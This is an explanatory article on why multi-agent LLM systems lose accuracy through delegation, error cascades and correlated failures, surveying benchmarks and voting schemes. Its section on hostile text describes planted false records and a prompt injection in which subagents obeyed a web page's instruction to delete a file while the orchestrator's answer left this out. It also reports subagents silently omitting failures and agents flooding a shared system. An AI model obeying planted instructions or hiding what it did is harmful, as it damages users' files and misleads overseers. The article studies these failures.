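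Each question was about the release years of five books, the ages at which people received a Nobel Prize, the economic growth rates of four countries, or the launch years of four products. Each type had an older version, with facts from 2021 or earlier, and a newer version, with facts from 2025 or 2026. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. Their training data ended between mid-2024 and mid-2025, so they could get the newer facts only by searching.

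| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |

Delegation made little difference on average for older facts, but it lowered scores by 9 to 11 points for newer ones. Across 32 comparisons (four models, four kinds of question and two periods), optional delegation did worse than the single agent in 22, better in seven and equally well in three. Forced delegation did worse in 21 and better in ten.

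When delegation is optional, the orchestrator can also answer from memory when its memory is wrong. The orchestrators answered 21% of the items from memory. In one case, gpt-oss-120b gave 2021 as the release year of *The Room on Rue Amélie* and named the wrong author. When it had to delegate, it gave the correct year, 2018.

A shortage of searches doesn't explain the losses. For five books, the single agent could make ten searches and open 15 pages. An orchestrator could call ten subagents, each allowed two searches and three pages, which doubled both totals. But a subagent had to stop after two searches, while the single agent could use most of its ten on one difficult book.

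The prompts also differed slightly. The single agent was told to search if it didn't know an answer, while the subagents were told to use their tools "judiciously" and only when unsure. The second wording may have led some subagents to rely on memory when they should have searched.

The test was also too small to show much of delegation's main advantage. Five look-ups don't come close to filling a modern context window, so the single agent had no serious problem for delegation to solve. The results are better evidence of what is lost in the exchange than of how the two methods would compare on a list of 500 books.

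### Large losses for GPT-5 and gains for Qwen

The averages hide big differences between models. These are the scores for newer books and growth rates:

| Question | Model | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | GPT-5 | 91% | 60% | 52% |
| Books | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| Books | gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 62% | 60% |
| Books | Qwen3-30B | 70% | 65% | 56% |
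| Growth rates | GPT-5 | 89% | 35% | 43% |
| Growth rates | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 73% | 73% |
| Growth rates | gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 73% | 70% |
| Growth rates | Qwen3-30B | 39% | 44% | 39% |

GPT-5 was the best single agent and lost the most from forced delegation. Across all 16 comparisons on newer facts, forced delegation lowered scores by nine points on average, and GPT-5's two losses account for more than half of that drop. A different choice of models could therefore have produced a much smaller average loss.

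Qwen3-30B did better with forced delegation than alone in six of its eight comparisons, including a 25-point gain on newer products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rose from 73% to 89% on older products. Qwen3-30B made the fewest tool calls of the four models, so it may have gained because a separate call for each item made it treat each as its own task. Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

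Some of these figures are rough because they come from few prompts. There are only 20 prompts for the newer book questions and 12 for the newer Nobel questions. On the Nobel questions, Qwen3-30B's single-agent score could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 53%. GPT-5's fall on growth rates is far too large to be chance.

### A novel becomes a song

One of the newer books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked its subagent for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The subagent returned 2015, which was correct for the song but didn't answer the user's question.

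The user's question contributed to the error, because it asked for the release year of "each of the following" and listed five titles without saying they were books. All five titles in a newer prompt were from 2026, so the model probably recognised none of them as books. A single agent can search for one title, find a bookseller's page, and guess that the other four are also books. An orchestrator has no search tool, so it must either guess what kind of work the titles are or leave that unspecified.

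In instructions about newer books, GPT-5 usually guessed the kind of work. When it named one, it was right 6% of the time under forced delegation and 4% under optional delegation. When GPT-5 was the single agent, the kind of work it named in its first search was right 63% of the time. For older books, GPT-5 was right 93% of the time under forced delegation because it knew the books. Adding detail to an instruction therefore helps when the orchestrator knows the item, but misleads when it doesn't.

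A single agent can also recover more easily from a wrong guess, because it made the guess itself and can compare it with the search results. A subagent receives the guess as part of its task. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, asked a subagent for the year of the most notable film called *The Calamity Club*, which is actually a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The subagent's search results mentioned the novel three times, but the subagent still looked for a film and guessed 1913. GPT-5 adopted that year as its final answer.

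Forbidding such additions would remove useful ones too. For *Sebring*, a title that could also refer to a city or a racetrack, the orchestrator added the author's name, Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right book. Users could probably have prevented many of the errors on newer books by writing "books" in the question. That wouldn't have helped with growth rates, where the question was clear and GPT-5 lost even more.

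### Details that the orchestrator leaves out

An orchestrator can also have important information and fail to pass it on. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured this while testing how well models build AI agents for businesses. In its scaffold, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and then delegates the programming to a subagent, which receives only what the orchestrator writes.

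Some of the finished programs had to read attached documents, whose contents arrived in a field called `file_data`. The orchestrator's instructions contained this name, but in one run an orchestrator using Claude Opus 4.8 told the subagent only that the text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked for the text under three other names, so the finished program never read the contracts it was supposed to review.

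The orchestrator failed to pass on the name in 29 of the 126 builds that involved attachments. The rate depended strongly on the model:

| Model | Builds in which the name was missing |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 of 18 |

On the contract-review task, builds that omitted the name averaged 0.18 and the others averaged 0.44. Weaker models lost the name more often and would probably have scored lower anyway, so the omission probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

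Business rules and customers' preferences are harder to trace than a field name, which either appears in the instruction or doesn't. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that the orchestrator loses some rules and preferences too, because Claude Opus 5 never lost the field name but still scored lower in their scaffold than in Claude Code, where the same agent reads the specification and writes the program.

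### Failures that the subagent does not report

Many websites refuse requests from automated programs and return a "403 Forbidden" error instead of the page. A single agent that gets this error can identify the failed page and try another, but when a subagent gets it, the orchestrator may never receive that information.

In one case from Stojanovska and colleagues, an orchestrator instructed its subagent to find a growth rate on the World Bank's website. The site blocked the subagent, which didn't report the block. The orchestrator then sent further requests, which were blocked too.

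Such errors occurred in 13% of the single agents' page visits, 17% of those under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. For the items affected, these were the shares of correct answers:

| What went wrong | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site refused access | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| The page had no readable text | 60% | 50% | 45% |

After a refusal, the gap between the single agent and the delegated set-ups was about 20 points, roughly twice the overall gap on newer facts. This suggests blocked pages are a particular problem for delegation. But the three set-ups did not visit the same pages, and some of the affected items may have been harder.

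The call limits may have contributed a little. A subagent could open at most three pages, while a single agent could use visits left over from the other books. Calls that failed for reasons outside the model's control didn't count towards either limit. The orchestrator can start a new subagent, but the new one won't have a list of the pages that failed unless the orchestrator passes it on, and the orchestrator may not have one either.

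A related problem is that a model may combine several items in one instruction. This was rare. It happened in 4.5% of gpt-oss-120b's requests when delegation was optional, and less often with the other models. In one case, a subagent had to find the release years of five books with only two searches.

### Correct answers rejected or requested again

When a subagent returns "2016" with no source, the orchestrator can't easily determine whether the answer came from the publisher's page or was a guess. It can accept the answer, challenge it or repeat the request.

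A subagent gave the correct year for *A Gathering of Shadows*, 2016, but the orchestrator, gpt-oss-120b, recalled 2022 and treated the subagent's answer as wrong. Such cases were rare. Orchestrators challenged about 3% of all answers and only 0.2% to 0.3% of the correct ones, so most of the answers they challenged were wrong.

The orchestrators may have challenged too few of the subagents' answers. If a quarter of the answers to newer questions were wrong, the orchestrators would have challenged only about one wrong answer in eight.

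A second opinion can be useful, but on newer facts, orchestrators were no more likely to ask for one when the answer was wrong. They sent the same task again after 8.6% of all answers and 8.8% of correct ones. GPT-5 did this most, repeating up to 54% of its requests for older growth rates.

Single agents repeat themselves too, usually by rewording a search. One model searched for "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and then for "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". Stojanovska and colleagues compared 5,577 pairs of consecutive searches. They judged that the second search added nothing to the first in 7% of pairs for single agents and 11% under delegation. GPT-5 accounted for most of the difference, as its rate rose from 8% to 19%.

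### What happened when the prompts changed

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two simple remedies. They told subagents to report any page they couldn't open, along with its address, and tested this on newer growth rates:

| Model | Set-up | Original prompt | Told to report failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Forced delegation | 35% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Optional delegation | 43% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Forced delegation | 73% | 64% |
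| gpt-oss-120b | Optional delegation | 70% | 62% |

GPT-5 improved by eight or nine points but remained far below its single-agent score of 89%. The other model's score fell by about the same amount. With 30 prompts per test, changes of this size in either direction could be due to chance.

Models were also told not to repeat equivalent searches. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen3-30B but rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. Neither model searched less often.

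The orchestrator could instead receive everything the subagent read and wrote, including its errors, but then delegation would no longer keep the search results out of the orchestrator's context.

### Newer models on longer tasks

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may write better instructions and reports, as Claude Opus 5 did in *AppSci-Bench*. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 166 office tasks, such as collecting data about a course and turning it into a spreadsheet and a presentation. Each model did every task once as a single agent and once as an orchestrator that could delegate to specialised subagents.

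| Model | Change in success rate with delegation allowed | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +10.2 points | 26 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +10.2 points | 20 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | +4.2 points | 16 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +3.6 points | 26 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.2 points | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0 points | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −4.2 points | 15 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −21.7 points | 9 | 45 |

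The gains of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max and the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol are too large to be due to chance, but the smaller changes in the other models could be.

A gain in this table doesn't always come from delegation, because the orchestrator could also do the whole task itself. It did so in 24 of the 26 tasks that MiniMax-M3 gained and in half of those that Kimi K3 gained. The evidence for delegation is better for Qwen3.8-Max, where subagents contributed to 14 of the 20 gains, most often by checking and repairing the work.

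Ding and colleagues attributed 33 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 45 losses and 14 of Claude Sonnet 5's 22 to faulty or unchecked results passed from one call to another. In one of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, a subagent assigned to analyse the workload of teaching assistants took only a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary details. Other subagents then built a spreadsheet and wrote emails from the summary without checking it. The single agent completed the same task correctly in about half as many steps.

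GPT-5.6 Sol also delegated in 93.5% of the tasks that the researchers judged one agent could handle efficiently, which created many more chances for something to be lost. It ran at medium reasoning effort, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 ran at their maximum. Ding and colleagues built their scaffold on Kimi Code, which may suit Kimi K3. The table is therefore a poor ranking of the models, but it shows that losses from delegation persist in models newer than GPT-5.

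### When only one agent knows the decisive fact

Two experiments in Anthropic's August 2026 report on multiagent systems test similar weaknesses among peers (agents of equal standing that exchange messages), not between an orchestrator and its subagents. Anthropic reports that agents can work together efficiently when they use each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble as peers. The results of Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that using agents as tools is less dependable than it sounds, at least when the input isn't well defined.

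One experiment uses hidden profiles, a kind of group task from social psychology. Every member of the group knows the facts that favour the wrong choice, while the facts that favour the right one are divided among them. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose among three places of refuge. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two places look better. But each agent also knows one fact that the others don't:

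- The river has risen to just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice, but no agent can work this out alone.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The second figure is high partly because the researchers chose most of the tasks from those that GPT-4.1 could usually solve with full information. The agents could generally use a fact once one of them had mentioned it. They failed because they settled on what they all already knew and didn't ask what else the others might know. Human groups have the same problem. On three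 of the tasks, they chose correctly 39% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts.

Anthropic gave groups of four Claude agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and ran 400 discussions per model. The Claude Mythos 5 groups chose the right option 85% of the time. The other groups did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option.

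An orchestrator avoids part of this problem because it receives every answer itself and doesn't have to win a vote. But its subagents still have to select which facts to report without access to the others' findings. For example, a subagent could easily leave out the river's height if nobody had asked about the bridge.

### When one source is unreliable

The other experiment tests the opposite mistake, believing too much. An agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it can't observe. It relies on four scouts, whose reports Anthropic scripted. One scout gives false reports at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent that a source may be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlap, so a false one eventually contradicts the others.

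Accuracy fell as the false reports became more frequent. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. Newer models were generally better at discounting the unreliable scout.

An agent that less readily accepted what other agents told it would do better in this experiment but worse in the other one, where the group needs to accept information from a single member who contradicts the rest. An orchestrator faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It should have accepted one subagent's date of 2016 for *A Gathering of Shadows* and questioned another's date of 1913 for *The Calamity Club*. Both subagents returned only a year, and including their sources would have made the choice much easier.

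### Hostile text in a summary

A web page or file may contain false information that somebody planted to mislead an AI agent. A subagent that reads it can pass the false information to the orchestrator in an ordinary-looking summary that omits the signs that it was planted.

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 180 questions about fictional events. The answers were in a folder of files, where the researchers had also planted false records that a careful reader could recognise as suspect. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself in Claude Code, it adopted the false answer once. It adopted the false answer 75 times when it had to rely on subagents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, and never when the subagents also ran Claude Opus 5.

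Delegation alone was therefore not the cause. The weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was more easily fooled, and its summaries mentioned the suspicious signs in only 96 of the 180 cases. Even when warned, the orchestrator adopted the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases. It also prevented some errors, since Haiku adopted the false answer 136 times when it worked alone. The combined system did better than Haiku alone but far worse than the stronger model alone.

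These figures apply to false records that Wang and Mannby designed so that only a careful reader would notice the problem. Some other versions fooled the stronger models even without delegation. The models in these tests resisted planted text that gave them an explicit command.

Other models have obeyed such commands. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which MiniMax-M3 used subagents to get programming advice from a web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. Two subagents carried out the deletion. One also returned the requested content, and the other confirmed the page's title, headings and topics. The orchestrator used their work, and its final answer did not mention the missing file.

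## How far does one error spread?

One wrong result can spoil every later step that relies on it. Researchers call this a cascade. The simplest way to estimate the risk is to suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that each succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then

$$p^n$$

If each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, the earlier tree of 156 calls would need about 99.93% reliability per call, or one error in roughly 1,500 calls.

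Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how many steps a model can complete with a chosen chance of success, $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% reliability per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, while one with 99.9% has the same chance at 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point in single-step reliability therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. The "illusion" in the paper's title refers to this effect, since scores on short questions can flatten while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, drew a gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" means that the model writes each token based on the ones before it.

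### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that no mistake is ever repaired. Suppose instead that an agent catches and fixes a share $c$ of its mistakes before they do any harm. The chance of a lasting mistake at each step is then

$$(1-p)(1-c)$$

An agent that is 99% reliable and catches nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable and catches none. A coding agent with good tests may come close to that catch rate, because failed tests reveal mistakes, but a subagent that guesses the year of a novel has no test to show that it guessed wrong.

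The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same throughout. If an early mistake makes later ones more likely, the agent will make more mistakes than the formula predicts. The extra mistakes matter when the task can tolerate a few, or when the agent could have repaired one but not five. They make no difference when the first mistake has already ruined the task.

Some steps matter far more than others. In the catalogue of 1,000 books, one wrong genre can affect only the 999 pairs that include that book, or 0.2% of the total. A mistake in the line of code that compares the years can affect all 499,500 pairs. A failed search for an irrelevant page may have no effect.

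### A chain, a tree and a vote

How far an error can spread depends on how the calls are connected. In a chain of 156 calls, where each call uses the previous call's result, an error in the first can affect the other 155. In the tree of 156 calls, the first call makes five calls, each of those makes five, and each of those makes five more. A wrong answer at the bottom of the tree can affect only the three calls above it.

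But instructions pass down the tree, so a bad instruction can do more damage than a bad answer. If one of the five calls just below the top misinterprets its part of the task, the error can spread to the 30 calls below it, and a mistake in the first call's instructions can spread to all 155 calls below the top.

Whether a wrong answer changes the final result also depends on how the calls above it combine the answers they receive. The next table assumes that every call is right 99% of the time and that errors are independent.

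| Arrangement | What has to go right | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 156 calls | Every call | 21% |
| Tree of 156 calls that counts entries | Every call | 21% |
| Tree of 156 calls that looks for one page | The four calls from the top down to that page | 96% |
| Vote among three calls | Any two calls | 99.97% |

The first two chances are equal because every call must be correct in both cases to get a perfect result. But a single error usually does less damage in the tree. If one of the 125 bottom calls miscounts its section, the total may be off by a few entries, whereas an early error in a chain can misdirect all the later work.

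The third row applies only if the branches without the page return nothing. If one of them returns a convincing wrong page, the call above has to choose between that page and the right one. The vote has the best chance partly because each of its calls answers the whole question, which works only if the question is small enough for one call.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's reliability stays constant over a long task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or recall facts, so its failures could only come from carrying out the steps.

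The seven open models in this experiment had to answer without writing any reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The growing length of the text and the mistakes in it were both possible causes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. They then measured whether the model correctly added the next number to the last total it had given, so an old mistake did not count as a new one.

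When all the earlier answers were right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as more of the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. It may happen because models are trained to predict likely text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes.

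Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers, which may have protected them. Removing old turns from the history helped the models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their own answers only partly solved the problem.

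A subagent that starts with an empty context gets a similar benefit, because it can't imitate mistakes it never reads. But this doesn't protect it from a wrong number in its instructions.

Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Words in one reply | Equivalent error rate |
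|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the formula to the second column. It shows the error rate per word that would produce the same result if the model never corrected itself, though a reasoning model may well correct itself. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six.

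These results come from 2025 models on a task that a few lines of Python would do perfectly. Real agents must also choose among many possible actions, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long work.

### How long a task can newer models finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works on them. METR estimates it from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, by fitting a curve of success against human working time.

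For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. If every minute of human work carried the same independent risk of failure, the ratio between the two horizons would be

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1$$

and the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. The real figure is lower, so GPT-5 failed more often on fairly short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at about a third.

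*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found another departure from the formula in METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, although a constant risk per minute would make the total risk 15 times as high. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

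Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5, but the estimates have become less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR had too few long tasks to estimate them more precisely. In January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

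METR added longer tasks in a November 20 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the feasible length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for METR's new tasks are also estimates.

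The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But plausible errors in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the same margin applies to an estimated horizon of one 40-hour week, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

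Figures for 80% success are harder to find. gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* puts Claude Mythos's 80% horizon at three to four hours in May 2026. The article is AI-generated, so I treat the figure with some caution, but if it is right, the 80% horizon would again be far below the 50% one.

METR's time horizons don't cover the long tasks that are easiest to divide among people. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A model with a one-week horizon can therefore still be very unlikely to solve them all. With 99% reliability on each problem, it would solve all 1,000 about once in 23,000 attempts.

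### Shorter horizons in everyday work

The horizons look much shorter in data from inside AI companies. Faisal, citing an analysis by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, reports that at 80% success, real tasks run to about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 41 times as long for Google (about six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (about nine hours).

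The comparison is rough, since employees choose what to give a model and don't time themselves as METR's contractors do. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Part of the gap may come from how easily an agent can find its own mistakes. METR's original tasks have clear criteria that a program can check, so an agent can often test its work and fix it. A mistake in a research plan or report may go unnoticed until a person reads it, and by then later steps depend on the mistake. Training is probably another reason, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR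 asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that depends on judgment, its staff considered none of the results useful.

### Faults that an agent repairs and faults that it passes on

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied recovery by inserting faults into a series of calculations. Each stage used the result of the one before, and the correct answer was always known. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the calculations, and the researchers tested each of five faults 30 times. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan application passing from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

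| Fault | Right final answer, plain arithmetic | Right final answer, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context is corrupted | 0% | 0% |
| Subagents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the model did the arithmetic itself, which it could not have done for a search. The first row therefore shows that a model can replace a tool whose job it can do itself. It does not show that models can recover from tool faults in general.

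The instruction was ambiguous about which operation was meant, and the model sometimes guessed correctly. Job titles seemed to help a little, but with 30 runs the difference between 30% and 40% could easily be chance.

Retrying didn't repair the last three faults. The fault was still in the prompt on the second attempt, so the model repeated the error, and the retry delayed its detection. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 performed much like Sonnet in the arithmetic version, except that Opus recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs.

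The researchers also varied the number of stages and inserted one error near the start. Leaving out tool faults, which never spread, these are the average numbers of later stages that went wrong:

| Stages in the pipeline | Later stages corrupted |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 4.67 |

This looks like a discovery about long pipelines, but most of it follows from how the test works. If a stage has to double the previous result and that result is wrong, a correct doubling gives a wrong answer. A pocket calculator would pass the error on in the same way. Three of the four faults corrupted every later stage, which in a pipeline of seven means five stages. The ambiguous instruction corrupted 3.7 on average, because the model sometimes recovered. The average over the four faults is then

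$$\frac{5 + 5 + 5 + 3.7}{4} \approx 4.7$$

Only the 3.7 figure depends on what the model did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is partly built in, and that a single agent carried out every stage, so the experiment doesn't show how separate agents would behave. In a real pipeline, some stages wouldn't use the faulty result, and others might have information that contradicts it.

In a further test, the model recovered from 67% of the faults that didn't involve tools when it received the correct result of the previous stage and permission to fix anything that looked wrong. With the same permission but without the correct result, it recovered from 8%. It could repair an error when it had something reliable to compare it with, but it rarely detected one unaided. An orchestrator that receives only a year from its subagent also has nothing reliable to compare it with.

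### Why copies of one model fail together

If three calls answer the same question independently and each is right 90% of the time, at least two of them are right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

If all three calls make the same errors, the vote is right only 90% of the time, and the second and third calls use more compute without improving accuracy.

Real copies probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that every copy gets the same 5% of questions wrong, that the copies make independent errors on the rest, and that each copy is right 90% of the time overall. A vote among three is then right 94.2% of the time, and adding voters can never raise that above 95%.

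METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such shared failures are common. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run of a two-hour task, it would fail all six of METR's runs on only one task in 64. It failed all six on about one in three, so further attempts at those tasks would mostly be wasted. Sinha and colleagues also found that majority voting added little to the number of steps a model could complete in the experiment with running totals.

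A group of agents can also lose a correct answer that one of them found. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on GPQA-Diamond science questions in which at least one agent was right in 95.5% of cases, but the group's final answer was right in only 87.4%.

Subagents that read different pages should make the same error less often, unless the error comes from their shared instruction. If three subagents all received GPT-5's request for the song "The Night We Met", they would probably all answer 2015, and their agreement would make that wrong answer look better supported.

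Shared errors can help when every part has to be right, because they make a perfect run more likely. If ten calls each label a batch of books and each is right 90% of the time, all ten are right in 35% of runs when their errors are independent, and in 90% of runs when they all fail together. The average number of bad batches is the same, but in the second case one run in ten gets every batch wrong.

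Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents with the same model, scaffold and context tend to act alike, even when they have many options, because nothing else distinguishes one agent from another. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of the 30 agents that started at the same time created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

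Choosing identical names is different from making identical errors, and Anthropic didn't measure how often its agents made the same mistake. In a closer example, agents that were free to build anything impressive mostly chose either a ray tracer (which draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and underlying models.

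Agents that act alike can cause trouble even if none of them makes a mistake that would matter by itself. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. A test with a single agent might have missed the problem, since one such program may leave enough capacity for its own jobs.

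## What makes these systems more reliable?

Using fewer subagents means fewer handoffs where information can get lost. Retrying can help when a tool fails, but retries in OrchestraBench did not help when the fault was still in the prompt. Stojanovska and colleagues tried two prompt changes on web look-ups, and neither clearly helped. Other remedies change the scaffold or the model. Of these, voting has produced the most striking result so far.

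### A million steps without a mistake

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, by moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Reasoning models that write out the whole solution usually manage five or six disks and almost always fail beyond that. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

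MAKER uses a new model call for each move. Each call receives a written strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. No call includes the full history, and the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

For each move, the scaffold collects answers until one of them leads every other by $k$ votes. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

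$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose the model makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, which is roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues report for short replies. The chance of a perfect solution with 20 disks is then:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| One vote (the first answer wins) | Practically zero |
| Two votes | 35% |
| Three votes | 99.9% |

MAKER required a lead of three votes for each move, so it needed more than three million calls. Longer tasks need few extra votes per move. At this error rate, a lead of four would give the same chance of success on a task a thousand times as long. But the scaffold has to vote on very small steps, because a call that made 10,000 moves at once would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts, and the scaffold would hardly ever find three correct answers to count.

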